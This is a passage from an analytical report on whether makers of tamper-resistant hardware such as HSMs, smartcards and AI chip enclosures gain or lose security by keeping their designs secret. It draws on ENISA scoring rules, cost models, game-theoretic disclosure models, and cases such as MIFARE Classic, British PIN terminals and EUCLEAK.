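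The scores reflect evaluators' experience and industry advice, and the developer, the laboratory and the certification body agree on the final figure for each product through discussion. Though the scores can't be converted into dollars or weeks, they show that people who attack such devices for a living think design knowledge is useful but rarely decisive. According to ENISA's advice on particular attacks, studying the layout of a mesh improves an attacker's chances of getting through it. When a sensor acts at a fixed value, ENISA also advises evaluators to consider how hard that value is to find, which may depend on whether the source code is open.

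### Why secrecy earns more points for smartcards

Smartcard evaluators give design secrecy much more weight. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft with the same legal status, assigns 0, 2, 4, 6 or 9 points for design knowledge in identification. The 9 points are for information that only a few people know and that normally never leaves the maker's premises. A smartcard needs 31 points to be rated high, so secrecy can supply 9 of the 31, or 29%, compared with 3 of 35, or about 9%, for a device with a security box.

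Secrecy can raise a card's rating by two levels. Suppose an attack on a smartcard scores 22 points apart from design knowledge, which would make the card enhanced-basic. If the attack depends on the most closely held information, the total becomes 31 and the card is rated high rather than moderate. If the maker keeps the necessary information only on highly secured computer systems, ENISA treats the attack as impractical and the card is rated high regardless of the other points. Both ratings hold only if the attacker has no easier way to succeed without the information.

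Part of the difference probably comes from the nature of chip designs. ENISA points out that the design of a modern chip fills huge databases and takes specialised software to interpret. Even with an insider's help, extracting useful data would take so long that the maker would probably notice. By contrast, a single drawing of the mesh could help someone attack the example device. Samples also matter less for smartcards, which are cheap. Using up to nine of them adds no points to the card's score, whereas using four functional samples of the example device adds 4 points to its score.

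Smartcard makers can also gain points by controlling test samples. These are versions of a product that let the evaluator run his own software or bypass some of the protections, so that he can find weak spots without destroying many cards. If an attack relies on such samples and the maker never lets them leave its organisation, the maker earns 9 points. The evaluator also has to estimate how difficult the attack would be without the samples, and the lower of the two totals usually counts. A maker could publish its entire design and still keep these samples to itself.

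The smartcard rules give makers a reason to keep their designs secret even if they doubt that secrecy makes customers safer. ENISA says that when a product is based on public source material, its design counts as public or at most restricted. The maker of such a product loses up to 9 points and has to recover them by making the attack harder in other ways.

### The cost of attacking many devices

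Both scoring systems add the points for identification and exploitation once each. They describe the effort of inventing an attack and repeating it one time, and give no indication of what it would cost to attack a thousand devices. A simple formula can. Let *F* be the fixed cost of devising the attack, *c* the cost of carrying it out on one device, and *N* the number of devices. The total cost is then

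*F* + *N*·*c*

Design secrecy adds a premium, *S*, to the fixed cost, because the attacker has to work out the design before he can write the instructions. It adds nothing to *c*, because the instructions contain everything he learned. As a proportion of the cost with an open design, the increase is

*S* / (*F* + *N*·*c*)

which shrinks as *N* grows. The table uses illustrative figures: *F* = $2 million, *S* = $3 million and *c* = $500.

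| Devices attacked | Total cost, open design | Total cost, closed design | Increase due to secrecy | Cost per device, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 million | $5.0 million | 150% | $2,000,500 and $5,000,500 |
| 1,000 | $2.5 million | $5.5 million | 120% | $2,500 and $5,500 |
| 10,000 | $7 million | $10 million | 43% | $700 and $1,000 |
| 100,000 | $52 million | $55 million | 6% | $520 and $550 |

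Secrecy makes the attack two and a half times as expensive for someone who needs to open only one device, such as a state with one captured missile. This helps explain why armed forces care so much about secrecy. If an attacker targets 100,000 devices, secrecy adds $30 per device.

Secrecy can still make an attack unprofitable. If a thief earns $1,500 from each device and spends $500 on it, he makes $1,000 per device towards his fixed cost. He breaks even after 2,000 devices if the design is open and 5,000 if it is closed. If he can get only 3,000 devices, the attack is profitable only if the design is open. But this protection lasts only until somebody else works out the design and sells or publishes the instructions.

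ENISA's smartcard rules assume that the first attacker shares everything with later ones, but a footnote calls this the worst case and notes that rival criminal organisations may not share. If five gangs each work out the design separately, each must do the extra work that secrecy adds. A maker could also raise *c* by giving every card a different mesh. The layout would then work more like a per-device key than a shared design, since a drawing of one card would be of little use against the next.

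The formula assumes that each device has its own keys. If one extraction yields a master key for all the devices, the attacker hardly needs to repeat the attack, and smartcard evaluators award no points for exploitation.

For AI chips that must carry out checks for rival states, a cheat would probably want to tamper with thousands of chips, so *c* would matter much more than *S*. Suppose it cost $20,000 to defeat the enclosure around each chip, and the other figures stayed the same. Tampering with 100,000 chips would cost $2.002 billion with an open design and $2.005 billion with a closed one, a difference of 0.15%. Nearly all the protection would come from the enclosure's strength. But nobody knows *c*, and Petrie and Aarne say it is difficult to estimate what defeating each additional device would cost a state.

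### How long a design stays secret

Secrecy is useful only while it lasts, and the MIFARE Classic shows that it can last for years and then fail suddenly. The Dutch company now called NXP began selling this contactless card chip in the mid-1990s. Transport operators used it for tickets, including London's Oyster card, and employers for building passes. The chip's cipher stayed secret for more than ten years.

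In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced at a hackers' congress in Berlin that they had recovered most of the cipher. Nohl, Evans, Starbug and colleagues published the details in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008). They reconstructed the cipher from microscope images of the chip, using largely automated image analysis, and from the messages that cards exchange with readers. The cipher's key was only 48 bits long, and the card had other flaws, including weak random numbers, so they could find any card's key within seconds once they had prepared a set of tables. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen also recovered the cipher, and published its results after a Dutch court refused NXP's request to block publication.

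Secrecy protected a weak cipher for over a decade. According to ENISA, issuers normally replace a generation of smartcards after three to five years, so the secret outlived several generations. But the new cards used the same cipher as the old ones, so when the secret came out, everything still in service was vulnerable at once. It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to the difficulty of the work, because few capable people may have tried. Nohl and his colleagues concluded that designers should not assume an algorithm can stay secret in any silicon chip.

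The reverse engineers worked from cards that anyone could buy, but thieves can also take a design directly from the company that made it. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported that hackers linked to China had access to NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020 and stole chip designs. NXP said that the theft caused it no material damage and that the data were too complex for anyone to copy its products easily. But copying a chip is harder than finding a weakness in it, so the designs could still help an attacker.

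The company did not find the intruders for more than two years. A maker has no reliable way to test whether a drawing is still secret, although it can test whether a mesh still works. A product can also keep its certification points after an undetected theft of the design, because evaluators score design knowledge by how well the maker protects it.

Automation is reducing the work needed to recover a design from the chip itself. Modern chips have far more wires than the MIFARE Classic, in more layers, and an analyst has to trace them through huge numbers of electron-microscope images. Software trained on one chip often fails on another because materials and manufacturing processes differ. *SAMSEM* (2025) describes an attempt to solve this by adapting a general-purpose image model from Meta, using images of 14 chips. The adapted model's error rate was below 1% on chips that had supplied some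 of the training images, but several times higher on chips that were new to it. The researchers wanted to help buyers check chips for malicious changes, but the same tool would help someone recover a secret design.

After tracing the wires, the analyst must still work out what the circuits do. The equipment is also expensive. ENISA's smartcard rules put a workstation for chip reverse engineering in the top category, for tools that cost more than €200,000. According to the rules, tools typically become cheaper and easier to obtain, so the categories will need revising from time to time.

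Cheaper reverse engineering reduces *S* in the formula. If the premium in the earlier example fell from $3 million to $300,000, secrecy would raise the cost of attacking a single device by 15% instead of 150%. The reduction would depend on what the maker hides. Better image analysis makes a chip's layout easier to recover, but it does little to reveal alarm thresholds and nothing to reveal test reports.

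## Whether publishing a design helps defenders or attackers more

A maker that hides a design from attackers also hides it from people who would have reported its flaws. Supporters of publication think the second group matters more, arguing that outside review leads to flaws being fixed. Hall and colleagues use the term "security by transparency" for this approach, in which developers invite outsiders to look for weaknesses, act on their reports and let them publish. The finder usually tells the developer privately and waits before publishing, to allow time for a fix. Once the flaw is published, other designers can also learn to avoid it.

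Either step can fail even for software, as Hoepman and Jacobs acknowledged, and hardware is harder both to examine and to repair.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Anderson (2005) proved in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He called a system closed if its flaws are harder to find and fix, whether because the source code is secret, the hardware resists inspection or the law forbids reporting defects.

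The proof starts from how testing improves large programs. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and each remaining bug takes longer to find. Under standard assumptions, after *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. If *K* is 1 and testers have worked for 10,000 hours, an attacker can expect to spend about 10,000 hours finding a flaw they missed.

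If hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find, testers who work without the design do the equivalent of only *t*/λ hours of testing, so they leave more flaws behind. An attacker who had the design would find these at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But an attacker who also lacks the design works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to *K*/*t*, the same as if the design were public.

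The two effects cancel only if secrecy hinders testers and attackers equally. If the testers have the design and the attackers do not, the attackers' rate falls to *K*/(λ*t*). Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly for commercial software, because tens of thousands of customers test early releases without the source code and soon do far more testing than the maker's staff. But customers do not test an HSM by trying to break into it. The maker and its laboratory do nearly all the physical testing of a mesh, and both can have the drawings.

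Anderson's formula can therefore show how much outside review a maker would need in order to benefit from publishing. If publication attracts *T* extra hours of testing, the attackers' rate becomes *K*/(*t* + *T*). This is lower than *K*/(λ*t*), the rate for a secret design, only if *T* is greater than (λ − 1)*t*. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. The table uses λ = 4, *K* = 1 and 2,000 hours of testing by a laboratory that has the design.

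| Situation | Hours an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Secret design | 8,000 |
| Secret design, after a leak | 2,000 |
| Published design, 1,000 hours of outside testing | 3,000 |
| Published design, 10,000 hours of outside testing | 12,000 |

Until a secret design leaks, publishing would have been better only if outsiders spent more than 6,000 hours testing the design, three times as much as the laboratory. After a leak, even a little outside testing leaves the published design better off than the secret one.

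These figures illustrate the trade-off but cannot predict the strength of a real enclosure. Anderson assumed that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one immediately. But a mesh may have only a few weaknesses, an attacker will look in the most promising places, and the maker cannot fix a card it has already sold.

Anderson did not regard the ideal conditions as realistic either, and wanted to identify the departures from them that favour one side. For example, a very large number of obscure bugs favours attackers. If a program has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so there is roughly a 0.1% chance that he has removed the one the attacker finds. Reviewers are more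 likely to find every flaw in a system that has few, which is a reason to expect more from a careful review of an enclosure than of a large program.

Another of Anderson's examples is banks' HSMs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them, though some of the manuals were online. This obscurity kept reviewers away while the weaknesses remained. In late 2000, researchers published the first attacks on the HSMs' command sets, which showed others where to look. Those others found so many more attacks that Anderson considered the technology largely ineffective.

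### Swire's account of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, an American law professor, began with two slogans that cannot both be right in general. Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains the disagreement by separating two effects of disclosure. Disclosure can alert attackers to weaknesses they would have missed, and it can help defenders by showing them that a weakness exists or how to fix it. The size of each effect determines which of four situations applies.

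| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. An intruder may fall in the first time, but if he survives he will avoid it afterwards and tell his friends where it is. Secrecy is therefore most useful against a first attack, and loses its value as attackers try repeatedly, learn from their attempts and share what they learn. A defender can restore some of the surprise by moving the pits between attacks.

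Another of Swire's examples resembles a tamper response. A program has twelve places where a hacker might break in, and at eleven of them the designer has set a trap that permanently freezes that copy. A hacker with one copy has a one-in-twelve chance of getting in. A hacker who can get more copies will ruin at most eleven before he finds the way in, and five or six on average. For hardware, the number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the price and availability of samples. A state that has captured one missile has only that one to work on, but a thief who wants to study a shop's card terminal can buy as many as he needs.

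Swire identified three assumptions behind the open source view: disclosure gives attackers little help, it leads to better defences, and it spreads those defences to others who need them. He concluded that disclosure helps most when a system has many users whom the designer cannot contact privately or order to make repairs. Armed forces can contact their users privately and order repairs, so they lose less by keeping secrets.

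For the example device, the answer depends on the type of information. The architecture belongs in the open source category, while the drawing of the mesh belongs in the military category, since a bank has no use for it. The evaluation findings would help both defenders and attackers, which suggests sharing them with customers the maker can identify.

### Park and Park's model of who looks for flaws

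Anderson and Swire say little about why anyone would choose to examine one system and not another. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*, model that choice. Some searchers are good and report the flaws they find so that the maker can fix them. Others are bad and exploit the flaws or sell them. Each searcher picks one system to examine, or none, and the first to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. If several people search the same system, searcher *i* wins with probability

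*w*(*s*ᵢ) / Σ*w*(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ is the searcher's skill, *w* is a function that increases with skill, and the sum covers everyone searching that system. A searcher with a weight of 2 who competes against two people with weights of 1 wins half the time.

Examining a closed system costs *k*, and examining an open one costs nothing. Good and bad searchers have the same range of skills, but bad searchers gain more by winning, because criminals and brokers generally pay far more for a flaw than a researcher can earn in bounties and reputation.

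In the simplest version, two searchers each choose between one open and one closed system. A searcher who expects a reward of *V* prefers the closed system only if his chance of winning there is higher by more than *k*/*V*, where *k* is the extra cost of searching it. Suppose that *k* is $20,000, and that a flaw is worth $200,000 to a bad searcher and $50,000 to a good one. The bad searcher will choose the closed system if his chance is more than 10 percentage points higher there, and the good one will choose it if his chance is more than 40 points higher. If the difference is between 10 and 40 points for both, the bad searcher chooses the closed system and the good one chooses the open system.

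If the cost is more than half of the bad searcher's reward (over $100,000 in this example), both searchers may avoid the closed system and search the open one, even though they have to compete there. Park and Park consider such high costs unrealistic because people have long found flaws in closed products.

Their main theorem extends the result to many searchers and many systems with different values and costs. Rewards now vary from person to person, and bad searchers only tend to have higher ones. Let β be the proportion of searchers who are bad. In any equilibrium (a situation in which no searcher could do better by choosing differently) where someone might search a closed system,

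bad searchers' share on closed systems > β > bad searchers' share on open systems

Each share is a proportion of first discoveries, weighted by the value of the system. If 20% of all searchers are bad, they make more than 20% of the first discoveries on closed systems and less than 20% on open ones.

### Why the number of searchers matters

The theorem compares the share of discoveries that are bad in open and closed systems. A closed system could have a high share of bad discoveries and still be safer, because perhaps nobody examines it. To show that open systems suffer fewer attacks overall, Park and Park must assume that there are enough searchers that someone will almost certainly examine each system. They also assume that very high rewards are more common among bad searchers than among good ones.

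The next table shows the effect with invented shares. It assumes that somebody is sure to examine the open system, and that bad searchers make 18% of first discoveries there and 40% on the closed system. The number of searchers in the model follows a Poisson distribution, so if the closed system attracts an average of *n* searchers, the chance that it attracts at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. For simplicity, the table keeps the 40% share fixed.

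| Average searchers on the closed system | Chance that someone finds a flaw in it | Chance that a bad searcher finds it first | Same chance for the open system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 63% | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 99% | 40% | 18% |

Secrecy reduces the danger in the first two rows and increases it in the others. Park and Park estimated how many searchers are needed for their result to hold, using one open and one closed system of equal value and assuming that 20% of searchers are bad. When good searchers' average reward was half that of bad ones, between 6 and 28 searchers across the two systems were enough, depending on the cost and on how much skill mattered. When the average rewards differed by only 5%, the number ranged from 15 to 4,303. The true numbers are probably lower, since these are cautious upper limits.

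### Testing the model on hardware

Reading a published drawing is free, but finding out whether an attacker could get through the mesh requires cards, equipment and skilled people. Park and Park acknowledge that their result does not necessarily hold if every searcher has costs, though it does hold if a few good searchers have none. When everyone has costs, competition lowers each searcher's chance of winning until only people who expect very large rewards examine either kind of system. The mix of good and bad searchers could then become the same for both. Park and Park still expect open systems to be more secure when the cost is small and the number of searchers is moderate.

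Physical testing is often expensive. Suppose testing an enclosure costs $300,000 with the drawings and $400,000 without them, and finding a flaw is worth $50,000 to a researcher and $1 million to a thief. The researcher won't test it in either case unless somebody pays for the work. The thief may go ahead in both cases, and publication saves him $100,000. Publishing the design therefore helps an attacker without getting the maker a review.

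The model fits other parts of the device better. Anyone can read firmware, an architecture description or a protocol specification at a desk. A university laboratory that already has the equipment may also be able to test a cheap product at little extra cost.

Few laboratories can attack a top-rated enclosure, so it could belong in the first two rows of the table, where secrecy reduces the danger. But the danger also depends on how long the device is in service. Park and Park suggest treating a long search as a series of games. If an average of 0.5 people examined the example device each year, an average of five would examine it over a ten-year service life, and someone would almost certainly find the flaw. To keep the ten-year average at 0.5, no more than one person could examine the device every 20 years, on average.

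Park and Park also count a discovery by a good searcher as a success, and do not model what happens afterwards. A flaw in a mesh or silicon already in use may never be repaired. Customers can still stop trusting the affected devices, store only less valuable keys in them or guard them more closely, but this takes time and money, and attackers may see the report of the flaw before customers do.

Evidence from software shows that the effect of disclosing a flaw depends heavily on whether defenders can fix it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. In a summary for an LSE blog, the researchers added that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended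 sooner. They attributed this to defenders applying countermeasures sooner. Full disclosure of a flaw in an enclosure could also let attacks start sooner, but they would end sooner only if customers had a countermeasure to apply.

Park and Park's explanation of who looks for flaws therefore also applies to hardware, because extra costs discourage poorly rewarded researchers before they discourage thieves. Their conclusion that open systems suffer fewer attacks holds only for parts of a device that outsiders can examine cheaply and the maker can still change. That includes most firmware, and also the chip and enclosure designs before production, if somebody reviews them in time.

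Park and Park also define openness more broadly than publication, to include promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports. A maker that did these things and supplied free sample cards would reduce researchers' costs without releasing the drawing of the mesh.

### Two failures of closed review

In Britain in the 2000s, shop customers typed their PINs into bank-approved terminals. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. Both models had passed Visa's evaluation. A model could qualify if defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if planting a PIN-stealing device was detectable, took more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000.

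Neither terminal met any of the four conditions. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson recorded card details and PINs from both without setting off an alarm, and repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for the BBC. Their paper, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, puts the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds. With the recorded data, a thief could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash.

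The individual defences mostly worked as their designers intended, and Drimer and colleagues found that both terminals protected the banks' and merchants' keys fairly well. But the card and the terminal exchanged the customer's data without encryption, over a connection outside the best-protected area. An evaluator who checked only the meshes and switches could have approved them without noticing that the system as a whole failed.

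The customers could not find out what the evaluators had checked. According to Drimer and colleagues, the banks' trade association, APACS, had approved the Ingenico terminal on the basis of "a secret report from an undisclosed laboratory". The terminal had a "Common Criteria" evaluation, but the British authority responsible for that scheme did not know of the device. APACS and the manufacturer of the Dione terminal refused to name the evaluators or release their reports.

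The case is also evidence against the idea that review reliably leads to repairs. The researchers informed the industry in November 2007 and published three months later. APACS refused to withdraw the terminals' certification, and they stayed in service. The banks could have reduced the danger without replacing the terminals, by issuing cards that supported encrypted PINs or by changing the data on the chip so that nobody could use it to copy the magnetic strip. Merchants chose the terminals from a list that the banks had approved, but customers risked losing the money. Those who could fix the problem therefore had less reason to do so than the customers had.

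EUCLEAK, a flaw in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, went unnoticed for longer. Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed it in *EUCLEAK* (2024). The time that the chips' cryptographic library took to complete one step of creating a digital signature varied slightly. Someone with a device containing the chip and suitable measuring equipment could use this variation to recover the device's private key. Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts.

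The flaw had survived for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had replaced the library in new devices, but owners could not update the firmware on older ones. An attacker needs physical possession of the device and obtains only that device's keys, which limits the harm. But an outsider found the flaw after laboratories that specialise in such attacks had repeatedly approved products containing it.

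Some of the 80 evaluations probably reused earlier work, since a laboratory may rely on what another has already done on the same library. Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then a second person can quickly find bugs in it. The same few laboratories, working from similar checklists, may all miss the same flaw.

These two cases don't give a reliable failure rate, because outsiders never hear about the flaws that a laboratory finds and the maker corrects before a product goes on sale. The cases also don't show that publishing the designs would have revealed the flaws sooner. But secrecy did not stop determined outsiders from finding them without the makers' help.

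### AI and the backlog of repairs

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws in software. Park and Park describe AI tools that find flaws at unprecedented speed and let more people take part, while human developers struggle to check the reports and release reliable fixes. As a result, the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws is growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count from a public ledger of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

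Park and Park think these changes would strengthen their result. Searchers who report flaws may become less motivated if nobody acts on their reports, and those who exploit flaws may earn more if AI makes exploitation cheaper. But a backlog also makes each reported flaw less valuable to defenders, and their model does not measure that loss. If a maker publishes its firmware's source code and then receives more reports than it can handle, attackers have the same code and more time to use it.

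For hardware, this evidence applies most directly to firmware and chip designs written as source code, which AI tools can read. It applies much less to meshes and potting compounds, because someone still has to buy cards and test them in a laboratory. Repairs can also take longer than they do for ordinary software. When Roche disclosed EUCLEAK, Infineon had written a patch for its library, but to his knowledge the patch had not yet passed certification.

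A maker can use these tools privately before production. An attacker who steals the design can use them too, and may have better ones after the chip has been on sale for several years.

### Review by laboratories under confidentiality

The main alternative to publishing a design is to show all of it to a contracted laboratory that promises to keep it confidential. This solves the problem found in the hardware version of Park and Park's model, because the laboratory receives a fee, the drawings and as many samples as it needs. It can also start before production, while the maker can still change the mesh. In Anderson's terms, the testers have the design and the attackers do not, which is the best case for the defender as long as the design stays secret.

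How well this works depends on the laboratory's incentives. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often far worse at finding flaws than the competitors and research students who attack a product after its release. A laboratory may lose customers if it fails too many products, while a student becomes well known for breaking a certified one. The problem is worse for smartcards because separate firms may supply the chip design, manufacturing, operating system and cryptographic library. Anderson argues that obscure designs make it easier for these firms to blame one another.

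Secrecy also removes much of the pressure to fix flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Park and Park quote, recalled that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and leave them unfixed, until people began publishing them routinely. But publication does not always bring a quick fix. Anderson's group once gave a vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

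A maker or certification authority could correct some of these weaknesses without publishing the drawings. The organisation that will rely on the device could choose and pay the laboratory. A second laboratory could examine the design before seeing the first one's results, and each could earn a bonus for every serious flaw it finds. The contract could also set a date after which the laboratory may tell customers about a flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it.

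Customers would also need more than a pass-or-fail result. A public summary could list the parts the testers examined, the attacks they considered, and the time, skill, equipment and samples that the easiest successful attack required. It could leave out the attack method and the weak spot. A British bank customer in 2008 could have learned from such a summary whether anyone had tested the connection between the card and the terminal.

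Outside researchers remain useful even when the laboratories do their work well, because they choose their own targets and do not depend on the maker for contracts. Publishing the firmware and the architecture lets them examine both cheaply. For the mesh, free samples and a bounty would probably attract more good researchers than a published drawing would, because researchers with only a drawing would still have to pay for the tests.

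## What an adversary with the full design can do

A maker that keeps its design secret still has to consider what an attacker could do with it, since he may steal it or reconstruct it from samples. The design helps him more against some parts of a device than others. Some defences depend on details that are the same in every unit, so he can learn them once and use them on every unit, while others force him to repeat nearly all the work on each device.

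### Who the full-design adversary is

An adversary with the full design has every design file and document, including the firmware source code, the alarm thresholds and the testers' reports. He can buy sample devices on the same terms as any customer and ruin as many as he can afford. But he has no keys from either the devices or the maker's offices. He also does not know facts about a particular device that are not part of its design, such as the exact capacitances of its mesh.

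Some attackers have the full design and something more:

| Additional advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The keys | Signing attestations or decrypting data on any computer, without opening a device |
| An insider's help | Getting special test samples, having false firmware signed, or altering a device before the maker seals it |
| Unlimited samples | Practising until an attempt rarely fails |

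A drawing saves an attacker much of the practice he would otherwise need. He can see where the conductors run, but he still has to learn how the materials behave under his tools and how much units vary.

The attacker's aim determines how much a failed attempt matters. Suppose he succeeds on 30% of devices and ruins the rest. A thief who wants the keys in one bank's HSM gets a single attempt and will probably fail. The owner of 10,000 AI chips who wants to run them without their built-in checks can try all of them and get about 3,000 that work. The same defence may therefore be adequate for the bank but not for the chips, even if both attackers have the same drawings.

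### Meshes and environmental sensors

A mesh detects a hole large enough to cut or disturb a conductor, and that size depends on the widths of the conductors and the gaps between them. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that if both are 0.1 mm wide, a hole 0.3 mm across is certain to sever a conductor. An attacker can read these dimensions from the drawing, but he still has to work through a smaller hole or keep the monitor from detecting the damage.

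The attacker can reuse less of the drawing on the next device if the maker varies the layout. Immler and colleagues compared two commercial HSMs. The IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758, has a four-layer mesh whose layout varies from device to device. The conductors on its most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart. HP's Atalla module has conductors 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart that form a single loop, which left no room for such variation. A drawing of the HP mesh would therefore be more useful to an attacker than a drawing of one IBM mesh.

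A buyer could not have learned this from the certificates, because both products held the top FIPS rating. HP also sold a version rated one level lower, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could see was that the higher-rated version erased its keys at extreme temperatures.

Such dimensions are hard to keep secret even within an industry. The payment-card industry's test requirements specify a minimum width and separation for the conductors in a mesh. The document is officially available only under a non-disclosure agreement, but Immler and colleagues point out that it is also on the Chinese web service Baidu.

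Disclosing the design can weaken environmental sensors more than it weakens a mesh. A sensor for cold, light, radiation or abnormal voltage triggers at a threshold that is usually the same in every unit, so an attacker who knows the threshold can plan to avoid triggering the sensor. This helps him only if he can do harm without crossing the threshold. Suppose a key memory starts to retain its data without power at a certain low temperature. If the alarm trips ten degrees above that temperature, the maker could safely publish the threshold, because an attacker can't chill the memory enough to preserve the key without setting off the alarm. If it trips ten degrees below, the device is protected only as long as the attacker doesn't know the threshold.

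The maker can check each threshold this way before production. If a safe threshold would cause too many false alarms, the maker has to change the component the sensor protects or accept that it is relying on secrecy. The attacker must also stay within every sensor's limits at once, on every device, while dealing with the mesh.

### Battery-backed monitors

A battery-backed monitor checks the mesh continuously, even during delivery, so the alarm is never off when an attacker has the device. But the monitor has to run for years on very little power, and Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a monitor with this constraint can't measure the enclosure sensitively enough to detect careful tampering.

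A simple monitor might check only that the mesh's resistance stays within a certain range. If the range is the same in every device, an attacker who has the design can try to imitate an undamaged mesh without first having to find out what the range is. He still has to reach the right place on each device without triggering the alarm, and a single mistake erases the keys.

Obermaier and Immler recommend putting more effort into enclosures based on physical unclonable functions (PUFs), which need no battery. These enclosures also depend less on a secret design. A simple monitor accepts the same range of values on every device of a given model, so a single disclosure weakens all of those devices. The capacitances of a random mesh differ from one device to the next, and the design files do not contain them.

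This weakness varies among battery-backed designs. Knowing the design helps an attacker less against a mesh whose layout differs in every unit, like the one around the IBM 4765, than against the HP mesh. But an attacker can work on an enclosure without a battery while it is switched off, when no alarm can respond, and the device can detect the damage only when someone next turns it on.

### Key erasure and disabling mechanisms

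The design files show an attacker which events trigger key erasure, how the signal reaches the key memory and how long erasure takes. On each device, he still has to prevent the erasure or extract the key before it finishes, because he can't use the design to recover a key that has been erased.

An adversary who knows the full design benefits most if all the alarms depend on one component, because he can concentrate on defeating it. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently. Publishing the plan of such a network would reveal how many sensors an attacker had to defeat, but would not reduce the number.

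The same reasoning applies to mechanisms that permanently disable a chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three:

- Capacitors, charged during normal operation, could release a damaging voltage into critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the main chip, so a maker could add it to existing products.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage is applied. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only while they were in the right configuration.
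- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy components on the chip's surface after a small electrical pulse. This is the most experimental of the options.

A mechanism outside the chip is easier to add, but an attacker who has the drawings may also find it easier to isolate. Antifuses spread through the chip leave no single part to remove. However, they need a high-voltage source, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) warns that an attacker might disable this source if it is outside the circuit that uses it. A full-design review should therefore examine both the mechanism and everything it needs to work.

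### How a cover produces its own key

The most detailed published example of an enclosure that needs no secret design is the cover that Immler and colleagues described in 2019. They made it with ordinary flexible circuit board technology and published its dimensions, layers, measuring circuit and processing steps.

The cover is 14 cm square. It has 16 transmitting conductors on one layer and 16 receiving conductors on another. They cross in 256 regions, each of which acts as a small capacitor of about 50,000 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads). Slight variations in the width and roughness of the copper make each capacitor a little different. To isolate these variations, the circuit sends opposite signals through two neighbouring transmitting conductors. The capacitance the two capacitors share cancels out, leaving a difference of at most about 132 femtofarads, or less than 0.3% of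 the total. The 256 regions yield 128 such differences.

To turn these differences into a key, the device first expresses each one as a number between −10,000 and 10,000 and subtracts the average of its group, which removes most of the effect of temperature. It then divides the scale into 40 intervals, each 500 units wide, and replaces each number with the label of its interval. The device derives the key from the resulting 128 labels.

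Noise could easily push a number near the edge of an interval into the next one. At the factory, the device therefore stores the distance from each number to the middle of its interval. For example, if the original number is 1,040 and its interval runs from 1,000 to 1,500, the middle is 1,250 and the device stores a correction of +210. If a later measurement gives 960, the corrected value is 1,170, which is still in the right interval. If tampering has reduced the number to 440, the corrected value is 650, which is outside that interval, so the device gets the wrong label. An error-correcting code then repairs a limited number of wrong labels.

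The stored corrections are called helper data. They show where a number lies within its interval but not which interval it is in, so an attacker who reads them should learn little about the key.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers to find out how unpredictable the labels were. Labels near the middle of the scale are more common than extreme ones, so an attacker who always guesses the most common label is right about once in 11 attempts, rather than once in 40. That is equivalent to 3.46 bits per label, or about 443 bits across 128 labels if the labels are independent. They are not entirely independent. In a test with 32 intervals, someone who knew the surrounding labels would have faced about 3.1 bits of uncertainty about the missing one, by a less cautious measure.

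At room temperature, at most 0.1% of the labels were wrong. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of the 128 is wrong at any start-up is about 12%, so the code is necessary. Between −20 °C and +60 °C, typically no more than three to five labels behaved erratically, but the researchers tested only three covers over this range. After repeated exposure to heat and humidity, most numbers returned almost exactly to their original values. The exceptions were in flaps that the researchers had left unsecured for the test.

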